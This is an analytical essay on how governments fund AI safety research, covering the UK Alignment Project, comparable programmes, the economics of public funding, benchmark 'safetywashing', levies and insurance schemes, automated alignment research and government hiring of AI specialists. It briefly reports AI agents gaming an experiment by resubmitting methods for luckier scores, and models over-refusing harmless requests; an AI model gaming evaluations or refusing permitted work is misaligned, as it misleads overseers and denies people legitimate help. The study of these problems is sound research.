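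The AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications for alignment research funding from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes how staff chose among them. They first assessed every application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, team ability and "actionability", which presumably means whether anyone could use the results. This left 101 applications. AISI then helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and expert reviewers and a moderation board examined the full proposals. In February 2026, seven months after the funding programme launched, AISI announced 60 winners.

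By then the fund had grown to more than £27 million, of which OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth. Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services also support the project, along with several charities and public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Apart from OpenAI's gift, the two announcements do not break down the total, so they don't show how much of it is public money.

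Some of the partners pay for researchers in their own countries. Canada's AI Safety Institute, through a research programme run by the research organisation CIFAR, pays for four Canadian researchers who won places in the Alignment Project. Two of them, Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang, belong to the Alberta institute Amii (Amii, 2026). This arrangement saves each country the cost of running its own competition, but adding up the national programmes would then count some projects twice.

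Winners get money, computing power, and regular advice from AISI's scientists. Their fields include mathematics, economics and cognitive science. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, for example, are using the economics of rules and information to study how AI systems should behave around people. One of their questions is what an AI system should remember and what it should forget. Designers can decide this for a machine but not for a human employee, so existing economic theory barely covers it.

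LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is using its grant to develop what it calls Scientist AI. One part of the system proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, and LawZero trains the checker to have as little tendency as possible to pursue its own goals. Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. The announcements don't list the advisers among those who assessed the proposals, but they also don't explain how the fund handled the potential conflict of interest. In a small field the best-qualified judges will often have something to gain, so a public fund should publish its rules for conflicts of interest.

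### From the call to a testable result

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford University won a grant for a project to make the training of AI models more predictable. The project fits the second question in the call, how to design systems that don't attempt dangerous actions.

An optimiser is the procedure for adjusting a model's internal numbers during training to reduce its errors. If the possible settings of those numbers form a landscape in which lower ground means fewer errors, ordinary optimisers behave somewhat like a ball that loses energy as it rolls downhill and comes to rest in one of many valleys. Models from two equally low valleys do equally well on the training tasks but could still behave differently in a new situation, and it is hard to predict which valley the ball will end up in.

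Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca had already developed a different optimiser, Energy Conserving Descent. The imaginary ball keeps its total energy, and researchers can calculate the probability of finding it in each part of the landscape. If this also holds for large models, they might be able to make the ball more likely to end up in the safer valleys.

According to the AI Security Institute, the grant is meant to test the optimiser at a meaningful scale. The researchers will also check whether a change to the attention blocks, the parts of a model that relate words to one another, makes training faster and improves performance, and whether the predictability lets them steer training towards better-aligned models.

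If the optimiser only made training faster, it would help developers build stronger models more cheaply, which would not count as progress on safety by the criterion in *Safetywashing*. It would count if it let researchers choose between two equally capable models, one of which behaved better in new situations. If the optimiser passed the first two tests but failed the third, taxpayers would have paid for capabilities research. Much basic research on training carries that risk, which is a poor reason to avoid the whole subject, but an official should decide before the results arrive which outcome the grant is for.

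The awards were announced less than a year before the end of 2026, which is early to expect a finished study of this kind.

### Other public programmes

Britain's Systemic Safety Grants are smaller and slightly older. They fund research on safety in the places where people use AI, such as hospitals, financial markets and transport networks, rather than on the alignment of the models. The call dates from October 2024 and the awards from April 2025, according to posts by the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI received more than 300 applications and chose 20 projects, each with a "seed" grant of up to £200,000, according to its *Strengthening AI Resilience*. The round therefore cost at most £4 million. Seed grants pay for early work that a larger funder might later take up, so the fair test is how many of the 20 projects found such a funder.

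ARIA, a British agency for unusually ambitious research, runs a programme called Safeguarded AI, which tries to develop AI systems with mathematical guarantees. A system controlling part of an electricity grid, for instance, would have to prove that its plan stayed within agreed limits, given a formal model of how the grid behaves. Even a correct proof would not prevent a blackout if that model were inaccurate. *A genealogy of AI safety* lists $74 million for ARIA, about twice the funding of the Alignment Project. ARIA's money backs one broad approach, while the Alignment Project spreads its funding over 60 teams. If ARIA's approach fails, most of the money will have bought only the knowledge that it failed, which is the kind of risk ARIA exists to take.

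The NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, America's main public programme for AI safety research, offered $20 million to American universities and non-profits over 2023 and 2024. Of that, $5 million came from a charity, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient), rather than the government. Testing a system on a fixed set of examples gives little assurance about how it will behave in unfamiliar conditions, so the programme invited work on detecting such conditions, monitoring systems in use and finding out how trained models work inside.

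Canada's $36.5 million and Australia's $19.7 million cover more than their contributions to the Alignment Project. *A genealogy of AI safety* also names the EU as a government funder, but its list of the largest funders gives no amount for the EU.

Counting only dedicated safety programmes understates public spending, probably by a lot, because governments also fund safety research through public institutions. Chinese organisations contributed to 6,772 of the safety articles from 2019 to 2024 in ETO's data, second only to American ones, and China's yearly output more than quadrupled over the period. Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, both public institutions, were among the three most prolific organisations in the world. The state pays most of their researchers' salaries, as it does at public universities in Germany, America and elsewhere. However, ETO defines safety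 broadly and includes work that many alignment researchers would not consider part of their field.

### What is known about the effects

Published evidence shows demand for the grants much more clearly than their effects. AISI has reported how many people applied, how many won and what some winners plan to do. None of this shows whether the winners have made any AI system safer, or whether they would have done the same work without the grant.

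The public release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and the companies' own hiring are likelier causes of most of the growth in safety papers than these programmes. Most of the rise reported in *Whose Safety?* came before the Alignment Project had chosen any winners, and the 20 Systemic Safety Grants were too few and too recent to explain the more than 1,200 papers published in 2025. The NSF's grants did begin early enough to have contributed something.

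AISI could learn more at little cost by following up with the 41 applicants it shortlisted but didn't fund. They passed the same first assessment as the winners and had the same help with their plans, so they make a better comparison than researchers picked at random. After two or three years, AISI could ask how many carried out their projects with other money. If few did, the grants probably made the winners' research possible, but if most did, the grants mainly saved other funders money.

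The comparison would be imperfect because the reviewers presumably chose the stronger proposals, so the winners ought to do somewhat better even if the money made no difference. AISI could reduce this problem by focusing on the proposals that narrowly succeeded or failed, but with only 101 in all, there might be too few of these to show anything but a large effect. It would also have to decide what counts as success. Papers and citations are easy to count, but it would be much better evidence if a developer changed how it trains a model because of a grantee's result.

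### Was money the limit?

Rejection rates are tempting evidence that the field lacks money, but they show less than they seem to.

| Programme | Applications | Awards | Share that won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic Safety Grants, April 2025 | More than 300 | 20 | Less than 7% |
| Alignment Project, first round, February 2026 | More than 800 | 60 | Less than 8% |
| Genesis Mission, July 2026 | More than 5,000 | 278 | Less than 6% |

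The Genesis Mission had more than $5 billion to spend, yet it rejected an even larger share of applicants than the safety programmes did. Large funds attract more applications, including weak ones, so success rates can be low at almost any level of funding.

The Alignment Project's two selection stages are more informative. It rejected about 700 applications at the first stage, when it was judging the ideas and the teams, and only 41 at the second. If the entire £27 million had gone to the first 60 projects, each would have received £450,000 on average, and funding the other 41 at the same rate would have cost about £18 million more. This is an upper estimate, since AISI planned a second round for the summer of 2026 and may have kept some money for it. A lack of money may therefore have stopped some of the 41 shortlisted projects, if the reviewers thought them good enough. The other 700 were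 more likely rejected because the proposal was off topic or the team wasn't ready, though a larger fund might have lowered its standards and accepted some of them.

Qualified people were scarce a few years ago. The *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimated that about 300 people worked full-time on technical safety research in 2022, with another 100 on subjects such as policy. One reader thought the analysis had missed dozens of organisations. Even so, the charities' plans for 2026 are very large relative to that workforce. Their expected giving is about $1.25 billion higher than in 2025. Half of that increase would pay for 1,250 more researchers for a year at $500,000 each, including overheads, which is about four times the technical workforce of 2022. The field has grown, but it would still need to recruit many people from other subjects. The Alignment Project's open call suggests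 that people in other subjects are available and will apply, even if most need help before they can propose something useful.

Funders also need staff to choose projects. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists two staff at the OpenAI Foundation for an expected $250 million of safety grants, and 70 at Coefficient for $1 billion. Two people can't read hundreds of detailed proposals a year, so they will tend to make a few large grants to organisations they already know. Charitable grants have become so large that one, of $160 million to the organisation of AISI's former chief scientist, was more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project. Public funds with panels of reviewers are slower, but they can find an unknown economist or physicist whom a busy charity would miss. With charities promising so much money, governments may contribute more through this kind of review than through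 extra funding.

More government funding at the present scale would not buy much computing power. If the estimate for Anthropic is roughly right, the company spends the equivalent of the entire Alignment Project on safety computing in less than three weeks. A £450,000 grant can pay for theory, small models or modest experiments on larger ones, but not for training a frontier model twice to see whether a different method makes the second one safer. AISI's offer of computing time helps, but such experiments would need either a national supercomputer or a developer's cooperation.

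Funding alone doesn't give researchers access to closed models. Anyone can study a model whose developer has published its parameters, but researchers need the developer's permission to study the internal workings of a closed frontier model, or an early version that behaved badly in testing. The UK government lists grants, computing power and mentoring among the Alignment Project's benefits, but not access to unreleased models, even though OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are among its backers. Outside researchers will choose questions they can answer without such access. If a government wants independent research on the newest models, it will probably have to negotiate access for its grantees or require it by law.

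## Should taxpayers pay, or the companies that build the systems?

Taxpayers have a good reason to pay for safety research that anyone can use and nobody can sell. They have much less reason to pay for a company to test and repair its own products. A government can also tax developers and give the money to independent researchers, so companies can pay for safety research without doing it themselves.

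### The argument for public money

Economists call something a public good if many people can use it without using it up, and if its maker cannot easily charge them for it. A published method for detecting hidden faults in AI models would be one. The case for public funding has four premises:

- Safety findings help every developer and the public, but whoever makes them can sell them for little or nothing.
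- Much of the harm from an unsafe model falls on people who neither built it nor bought it.
- A developer in a race loses customers if it stops to do safety work that its rivals skip.
- Researchers outside the companies can publish results that a developer would prefer to keep quiet.

Companies will fund less safety research than society would want if they cannot sell their findings, do not pay for much of the damage from accidents, and fear falling behind competitors. If outside researchers are freer to publish, some of the money needed to fill that gap should go to them.

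*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) says that research costs come before anyone knows whether there is anything to find. It argues that companies probably supply too little exploratory safety research and that public grants remain essential, though it says it is unclear how much future work will be exploratory rather than routine improvement.

### Two developers and one discovery

Here is an example with invented numbers. Developers A and B sell similar models. A $60 million research project would produce a better way to find a dangerous fault. This would save each developer $40 million in accidents and repairs and prevent $100 million of harm to the public, a total benefit of $180 million, or three times the project's cost. But if A pays for the project alone and B copies the published method, A loses $20 million.

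| Who pays the $60 million | A's net gain | B's net gain | The public's net gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, so no project | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A alone | −20 | 40 | 100 | 120 |
| A and B equally | 10 | 10 | 100 | 120 |
| Taxpayers | 40 | 40 | 40 | 120 |

(All gains are in millions of dollars.)

Two companies might sign a contract to split the cost of safety research, and both would benefit. With a dozen companies, each would be tempted to let the others pay. The largest developers do run a joint fund through the Frontier Model Forum, but its grants are tiny compared with the developers' budgets.

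A contract also fails if most of the benefit goes to the public. If the method saved each developer only $20 million, splitting the bill would leave both $10 million worse off, so they would refuse, even though the discovery would still be worth $140 million.

Competition can also stop a company from funding a project that would otherwise be profitable. If the project costs only $30 million, A would gain $10 million by paying for it alone. But if the work also delays A's next model by a few weeks, and customers worth $15 million in profit move to B, A would lose $5 million overall and drop the project.

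It is plausible that competition leads AI developers to do less safety research, but how often this happens is uncertain, and nobody can say how much research is lost. Bengio and colleagues warn that a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to a less cautious one. ARI's *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), a memo from an American advocacy group, cites reports that OpenAI rushed its safety tests of GPT-4o in 2024 to keep its lead. But the previous edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) acknowledged that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, and relied on economic theory and evidence from other fields.

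### What companies will pay for anyway

Companies lose money when their products fail, so they will pay for some safety work on their own. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) notes that economists of product safety generally accept this. The incentive weakens when buyers cannot tell how safe a product is, or when it harms other people, such as pedestrians hit by a self-driving car.

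Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Each agency's cost for a unit of output is

*c* = *a* + *b* / *n*^*β*

where *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* measures how expensive its mistakes are, *n* is the effective amount of safety training data, and *β* measures how fast the model learns from it. If *β* were 0.5, an agency would need four times as much data to halve the cost of mistakes.

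The supplier decides how much safety training to do and then bargains with each agency over its fee. Each agency can then add its own training, which helps nobody else. Tsoy finds that competition generally makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The supplier may spend too little, because bargaining leaves it with only part of the value its work creates. So in this model the shortage is in the shared training, as the public-good argument predicts. The model covers everyday errors but not catastrophes.

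The market argument for public funding is therefore weak for work such as reducing factual mistakes or stopping a shop's chatbot from insulting customers. It is strongest for four other kinds of work:

- **Defences against misuse that harms outsiders.** The victims of weapons, fraud or fake intimate images are usually not the developer's customers.
- **Methods of evaluation.** A better test for dangerous capabilities helps regulators and every developer, including the one whose model fails it.
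- **Basic alignment research for future models.** No customer is paying today to fix a fault that may appear in a model several years from now.
- **Checks on developers' claims.** A company has little reason to pay someone to show that its safety report is wrong.

Outsiders are only partly independent, though. An academic who needs a developer's permission to study its model, or its donated computing time to run the experiment, also has a reason to soften any criticism. A government that wants its national AI industry to do well may not welcome unfavorable results either.

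### Can a funder tell safety research from capabilities research?

Some safety work also makes models more capable, so public grants might speed up the development they are supposed to make safer. *Safetywashing*, by Ren and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and several universities, lists grant applications as one cause of confusion between safety and capabilities work, since researchers can describe ordinary capabilities work as safety work to please a funder.

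To measure the overlap, the researchers combined 12 standard tests into a general ability score for each of 26 chat models. This score captured about 71% of the variation in the models' test results. They then calculated the correlation between each safety benchmark's ranking of the models and the ranking by general ability. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

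| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral judgements | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving the answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that get round safety training | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
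| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, so the top three benchmarks are hard to distinguish from capability tests. About half of the safety benchmarks in the study had this problem. TruthfulQA was therefore a poor target for a grant, and sycophancy was a better one because more capable models did worse on it.

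A project may still merit funding even if scores on its safety benchmark correlate highly with general ability across models. A funder can ask the researcher to measure the same model's safety and general ability before and after applying the new method. *Safetywashing* expresses doubt that such rules last, because researchers have abandoned similar ones before, but a public funder could make this one a condition of the grant.

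Later studies have partly confirmed the finding. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 48 usable benchmarks. Model rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to rankings on capability tests than to one another, although more capable models tended to do worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. In one well-known bias test, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is then asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might pick John because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly.

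Refusing harmful requests was an exception, because it did not simply follow general ability. But models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A grant that rewarded only refusals might therefore produce an annoyingly cautious model, and the developer would have a commercial reason to make it less cautious.

How a safety test is scored can matter as much as its topic. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines R-Judge, a test in which models judge whether records of AI agents' actions are safe or unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 out of 1 on the test's main measure, ahead of five of the 21 real models. Scores on a measure that gave equal weight to safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with the models' general knowledge. For a measure that counted only how often models recognised the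 safe records, the correlation was 0.16. These figures are rough because there were so few models, but a funder that paid by results would have to choose the measure carefully.

There is also some evidence that dedicated safety work helps. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of studies of AI agents, reports that safety-specific training made agents less vulnerable than general improvement alone would predict. A funder should distrust a single benchmark score, but it can still try to distinguish safety research from research that improves systems generally.

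### Subsidies, displacement and delay

In the example of the two developers, taxpayers spend $60 million and the companies together gain $80 million, which looks unfair when the companies are rich. Ramzanali (2026) complains in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that preferential tax policies already help to pay for the AI boom, which contributes little to public revenue. The case for paying is that the public still gains $40 million, and that nobody gains anything if the government refuses. The government could also recover the $60 million from the developers, which would keep the benefits and remove most of the unfairness.

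Public money may also displace private money. If a developer would have paid for a $30 million project, a grant only saves the developer $30 million. Nobody can measure how common this is in AI safety while developers keep their safety budgets secret. The risk is probably small for checks on developers' claims, which developers would not fund, and large for work that makes their products more reliable. Government grants could also displace charitable ones, now that charities have so much money to give.

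Tax credits are especially prone to this problem. ARI proposes one for eight areas of research, including alignment, interpretability, robustness and data privacy. By the rough estimate given earlier, safety computing cost Anthropic $390 million in the first half of 2026. A credit at an assumed rate of 20% would have given the company $78 million for work it was already doing. A credit limited to spending above the previous year's level would waste less, but a company that doubles in size every few months could claim it without changing its priorities.

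Money also cannot quickly produce experienced researchers or give outsiders access to closed models. If every qualified person already has a job, a larger grant budget may only raise salaries. These limits are a good reason to spend some of the money on training and to require access by law, but they don't justify spending nothing, because new people will not enter the field without jobs to apply for.

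Finally, governments can end up funding research instead of regulating. Announcing a research fund is easier for a minister than proposing a licensing law, because the companies will fight the law. Congress has moved faster on the Great American AI Act's research bills than on its separate safety bill. Nobody yet knows how to prove a model safe, as supporters of research can point out, so it makes sense to wait before requiring proof. But existing methods are enough for a legislature to require incident reports, access for testers and protection against theft.

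### Four ways to make developers pay

**A levy** moves money from developers to a public fund. It protects independence best, because a developer cannot withhold the money from a researcher whose results it dislikes. Ramzanali lists many possible things to tax, including revenue, chips, data centres and tokens. A chip tax would reach companies that train large models but sell little, though universities that buy the same chips might need an exemption. A revenue tax is simpler. At its third-quarter 2026 pace, Anthropic's revenue is about $67 billion a year, so a 0.1% levy on that company alone would raise about $67 million, nearly twice the value of Britain's Alignment Project.

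Most recent proposals to tax AI would spend the money on things other than safety research. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on the use of models to deal with the economic effects of automation. A House bill would tax tokens or revenue to pay for jobs if AI caused mass unemployment (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would tax companies with more than $200 million in annual AI sales and pay a dividend to every American, with any surplus going to health care, education and housing (The Next Web, 2026). *Data Taxation*, a proposal on an online forum, is an exception. It would tax the data used to train general AI systems, partly to slow their development, and suggests safety research as one use for the proceeds. Research would have to compete with these other causes unless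 the law reserved a share for it. A fund financed by AI revenue would also do better when the industry grew, which might make its managers less keen on research that could slow the industry down.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that developers set up a pooled fund to pay for outside assessments, so that no assessor would be paid by a single developer. It cites the collapse of the energy company Enron as a warning about overseers who depend financially on the company they oversee. If membership in the fund were voluntary, though, a developer could leave after an unfavorable assessment.

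**A required spending share** gives researchers the least independence, because the developer employs them and can decide what they study and publish. Its main advantage is that these researchers can work with unreleased models and large amounts of computing power. The law could require developers to give outside researchers part of the share as computing time, with no right to veto publication. Regulators would still have to define what counts toward the share and audit it, the same problems that made OpenAI's 20% pledge hard to check.

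Liability makes a developer pay for harm after it happens, which gives the developer a reason to find faults beforehand. It does not directly fund independent research. It might also discourage a company from investigating a danger, because a memo describing the danger could become evidence in court. And a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

Compulsory insurance could deal with part of this. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests that requiring AI companies to join a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, would in effect make them join a shared research venture, because every member would gain from fewer claims. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that the government act as insurer and use some of the revenue to add to developers' own contributions to research. Under the usual formula for this kind of matching,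 a project's total budget is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If one developer gives $4 million, the government adds nothing, but if four developers give $1 million each, it adds $12 million, for a total of $16 million.

The proposal rewards work that many developers want, which is a fair sign of a public good. Developers could cheat by funding one another's projects, a risk acknowledged in the proposal. It would also do little for research that would embarrass every developer, since none would make the first contribution.

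**A condition of licensing** would let a regulator refuse a release until the developer had paid for particular tests or studies. The regulator should choose the tester, because a tester chosen and paid by the developer would have a reason to please it. A large advantage of licensing over a levy is that it can give outside researchers access to a model before release. In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum level of safety increased investment, but a strict minimum reduced profits and might slow adoption or drive the supplier out of the market.

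A levy and a licence condition would work well together. The levy would pay for research of general use, and the licence would require each developer to pay for tests of its own model and give researchers access to it. Taxpayers would then mainly need to provide money while the levy was being set up and to pay for research on subjects that the industry had persuaded the fund to neglect.

### If AI systems do the research

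All of this assumes that people do the research. AI agents can now do some of it, which could change what the funding should pay for.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports an experiment in which agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten faults, including sycophancy and deception. For each fault, five agents spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing training methods, trying them on a small model and sharing their scores. The researchers tested the results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. They also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety for ideas on seven of the faults, allowing up to eight hours for each idea.

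The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a researcher. A full run by five agents cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for eight hours of one researcher's time. These figures exclude the chips used to train the small models.

The contest was unfair to the humans, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents tried roughly 150 methods for each fault and kept the best, while the people submitted an idea and could not revise it. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of attempts, for instance by resubmitting the same method to try for a luckier score, though none of those attempts became a reported result. Two of the three authors are at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme, and Anthropic sells the model that did the work. Still, the result seriously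 challenges the case for paying people to improve scores on existing safety benchmarks.

Progress in much alignment research can't be measured by a score. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI worry about tasks on which human judgement is itself unreliable, such as deciding whether a hundred reassuring experiments show that a model is safe. If the experiments share a mistaken assumption, together they may provide little more evidence than one would. AI agents built from the same model are likely to share mistakes, and training them to satisfy human reviewers may leave mainly the errors that reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues expect that people will eventually act rather like a funding body, judging the agents' work and allocating resources.

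Computing power would then take a larger share of the budget. Chen and colleagues could train each small model in about 30 minutes on one chip. But they expect some harder faults to appear only when an agent works for days, and they expect researchers to need many such runs to study them. Better methods can reduce the cost. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) describes automated tests in which one agent reviewed each round and suggested ideas for the next, which cut the computing needed to find a particular kind of misbehaviour by a factor of 2.2.

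The average Alignment Project grant of £450,000 (about $600,000) would pay for two years of one researcher's time at $150 an hour, or about 150,000 hours of an AI agent's time at $4 an hour. When a good benchmark can measure a fault, a public funder should probably spend most of its money on agent time and chips. It would still need people to build the benchmark and to decide whether a better score meant the model was safer.

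## How short of AI specialists are governments, and why?

Governments are probably very short of people who can test frontier models, but most published figures count digital or data staff instead. Of 459 new AI doctorate holders in a 2024 survey of the United States and Canada, nine went to work for a government. Low pay explains a good deal of this, but it can't be the only reason, because 145 of the same group went to universities, which also usually pay much less than AI companies.

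### What the figures count

The survey figures come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of statistics on AI. It puts government's share at 1.96%, universities' at 31.59% and industry's at 62.75%, and the numbers of people are derived from its charts. In 2021 only two of these graduates, or 0.7%, joined governments. The figures cover first jobs, so they leave out anyone who joins a government after several years at a developer, which is the experience a testing institute needs most. They also don't show whether any of the nine works on AI safety.

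Britain's National Audit Office (NAO), which examines public spending for Parliament, counted digital professionals, a much wider group than AI specialists. It found that they made up 4% of civil servants, compared with 8–12% of staff in other sectors, according to Civil Service World's *Civil service's digital skills gap is 'getting worse' and threatening reforms*. Departments had 4,100 digital vacancies in October 2022, and 37% of their recruitment campaigns failed. According to The Independent, a later NAO report on AI in government put the vacancies at about 4,000. Many of these jobs involve building websites or running networks, so the figure is a poor guide to how many machine-learning researchers Britain lacked.

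*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined staff who use and build AI at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority. The IRS listed 126 uses of AI in June 2025. One of its research groups lost 63 employees who had worked on AI at least part-time. The agency planned to use more AI, but it had not identified the skills it needed or planned how to get them. According to FEDweek, GAO also found that the Defense Department could not say who should count as an AI worker.

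Surveys of regulators bear more directly on oversight. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) covers 130 central banks and other financial authorities. Of these, 48% named a lack of AI training and 47% a lack of talent as obstacles to their own use of AI, for instance to detect market abuse. Most regulators in the survey also had difficulty monitoring the industry's AI, largely because they lacked expertise or resources, according to FStech's *Regulators lag behind FSIs in AI adoption, report finds*. A financial regulator mostly needs to understand how a bank uses somebody else's model, which is easier than testing the model for dangerous capabilities.

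### The pay gap

The General Schedule, a 15-grade scale, sets the pay of most white-collar federal employees in America. In June 2026 the White House's Office of Management and Budget advertised a job at the top grade, *Supervisory Program Analyst (Artificial Intelligence)* (2026), for between $169,279 and $197,200, the schedule's ceiling for 2026. Some federal employees are on other scales, but even these stop at around $250,000, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump. The institute says this is a fraction of what industry offers even the median AI specialist.

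Pay at a frontier developer is harder to state as one number, because employees often receive part of it in shares. Two rough figures from earlier give a plausible range. Chen and colleagues priced a researcher's time at $150 an hour, which comes to $312,000 for a year of 2,080 hours. The estimate of developers' spending on safety staff assumed $1 million a person, including benefits and office space. If $800,000 of that were salary and shares, a researcher moving to government would take these cuts:

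| Assumed pay at the developer | Cut at the General Schedule ceiling ($197,200) | Cut at the highest federal scales (about $250,000) |
|---|---|---|
| $312,000 | 37% | 20% |
| $800,000 | 75% | 69% |

The table understates the pay gap, since a new government recruit would often start below the ceiling. A person can live very comfortably on $197,200, but someone with a large mortgage in San Francisco may not be able to afford a 75% pay cut, however much they like the work.

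Raising the salary ceiling would not help an agency that could not afford higher salaries. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) gives CAISI's allocation as $10 million a year. Fifty employees at the present ceiling would cost $9.9 million in salaries alone, leaving almost nothing for benefits or computing power. Paying them $800,000 each would cost $40 million.

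British officials also blame pay. They told Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, that "pay constraints" kept departments from competing for candidates for the hardest-to-fill jobs. According to DIGIT, the committee accepted that recruitment was difficult but called some of the shortages "self-inflicted", because departments had limited digital staff numbers while trying to recruit more.

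The choices of new doctorate holders are the best evidence that specialists care about more than pay. Universities hired about 16 of them for every one who joined a government. Between 2022 and 2024, the number entering universities, government and industry rose by 80, and universities accounted for 66 of the increase. Some who went to universities probably couldn't get the industry job they wanted. Others presumably gave up much higher pay for the freedom to choose their research questions and publish their results, which governments could also offer.

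There is also plenty of interest in public work. More than 3,700 people applied to a policy fellowship, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026). The fellowship covers many subjects and isn't a government job, so the figure doesn't show how many machine-learning researchers would work in government.

### Slow hiring and missing job categories

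Before an American agency can advertise a job, a manager has to write a description of it. A specialist then matches the description to an official standard, which determines the job's title, pay level and "occupational series" (a family of similar jobs). The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which writes the standards, explains these steps in *Hiring is hard*.

Machine-learning research does not fit well into existing federal job categories. A 2020 law required OPM to create an occupational series for AI work or update an existing one (Hinton, 2024, *The Artificial Intelligence Classification Policy and Talent Acquisition Guidance*). GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that OPM had done neither, and this was still true in May 2024, although OPM had by then estimated the number of AI jobs. In April 2026, OPM issued a new standard for administrative information technology jobs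 (Kupor, 2026, *Issuance of the Competency Based Position Classification Standard*). The standard may help agencies hire people to run their software, but it probably helps less with hiring researchers to invent tests for deception in AI models.

The wrong job category can lead a personnel officer to reject a good researcher for lacking experience managing networks. But this is a weak explanation for the whole shortage, because a manager can often hire the same person as a computer scientist or use one of several special hiring powers.

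Delay is probably a more serious obstacle than pay. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a study based partly on interviews with practitioners, looked at how the US government could bring in outside experts during an AI emergency. According to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's summary of the study, suitable legal routes exist, but long hiring times, security clearances and conflict-of-interest rules slow them down. A developer that can make an offer within weeks will often hire candidates who would have accepted the government's salary.

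OPM has also lost many of the people who might speed things up. Its staff shrank by 1,052, or 35%, between December 2024 and March 2026, and 57% of those who left had at least 11 years' service, according to MeriTalk (2026).

### Citizenship and clearance

Most American civil service jobs are open only to citizens. The AI Index reports that 55% of the people who earned doctorates in AI software fields at American universities in 2024 were not US residents. This group of about 6,000 graduates is broader than the 459 in the job survey, but an agency that hires only citizens cannot hire more than half of it. Companies and universities can sponsor visas. Stanford HAI expects the number of foreign graduates to fall because the government has revoked student visas and discouraged applications.

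Security clearance requirements further reduce the number of available specialists. Officials need clearance to compare a model's answers with secret information about weapons, and the background checks take time. The evidence that this deters AI researchers in particular comes mainly from interviews, which can't show how many people gave up. Agencies could reduce the problem by letting new staff start on tests that use no secret material while they wait for clearance.

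### Chips, models and job security

Machine-learning researchers need chips for much of their work. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* argues that an enlarged CAISI would need its own high-security computing facilities as well as specialists. Many financial regulators have not met much more basic needs. In the Cambridge survey, 46% used no cloud computing and 24% used no foundation models, which are general-purpose models that other organisations build on.

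Even a well-equipped government team may not have access to a developer's latest model. Zvi (2026) reports in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* that AISI first tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview that was substantially weaker than the final one. Anthropic's own staff could have used the newer version. Better access to new models is a plausible reason for an ambitious researcher to stay in industry, but nobody seems to have asked the specialists who turned down government jobs how much it mattered to them.

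Government AI specialists can also lose their jobs for political reasons. New US federal employees serve a probationary period in which the government can dismiss them relatively easily. New institutes are especially exposed to cuts in probationary staff because most of their employees are recent recruits. *On the US AI Safety Institute*, published by Hyperdimensional, reports that nearly everyone at CAISI was on probation in early 2025. Lawfare reported that in February 2025 the administration announced plans to dismiss 497 probationary employees at CAISI's parent agency. In 2026, CAISI's director lost his job within days of being hired.

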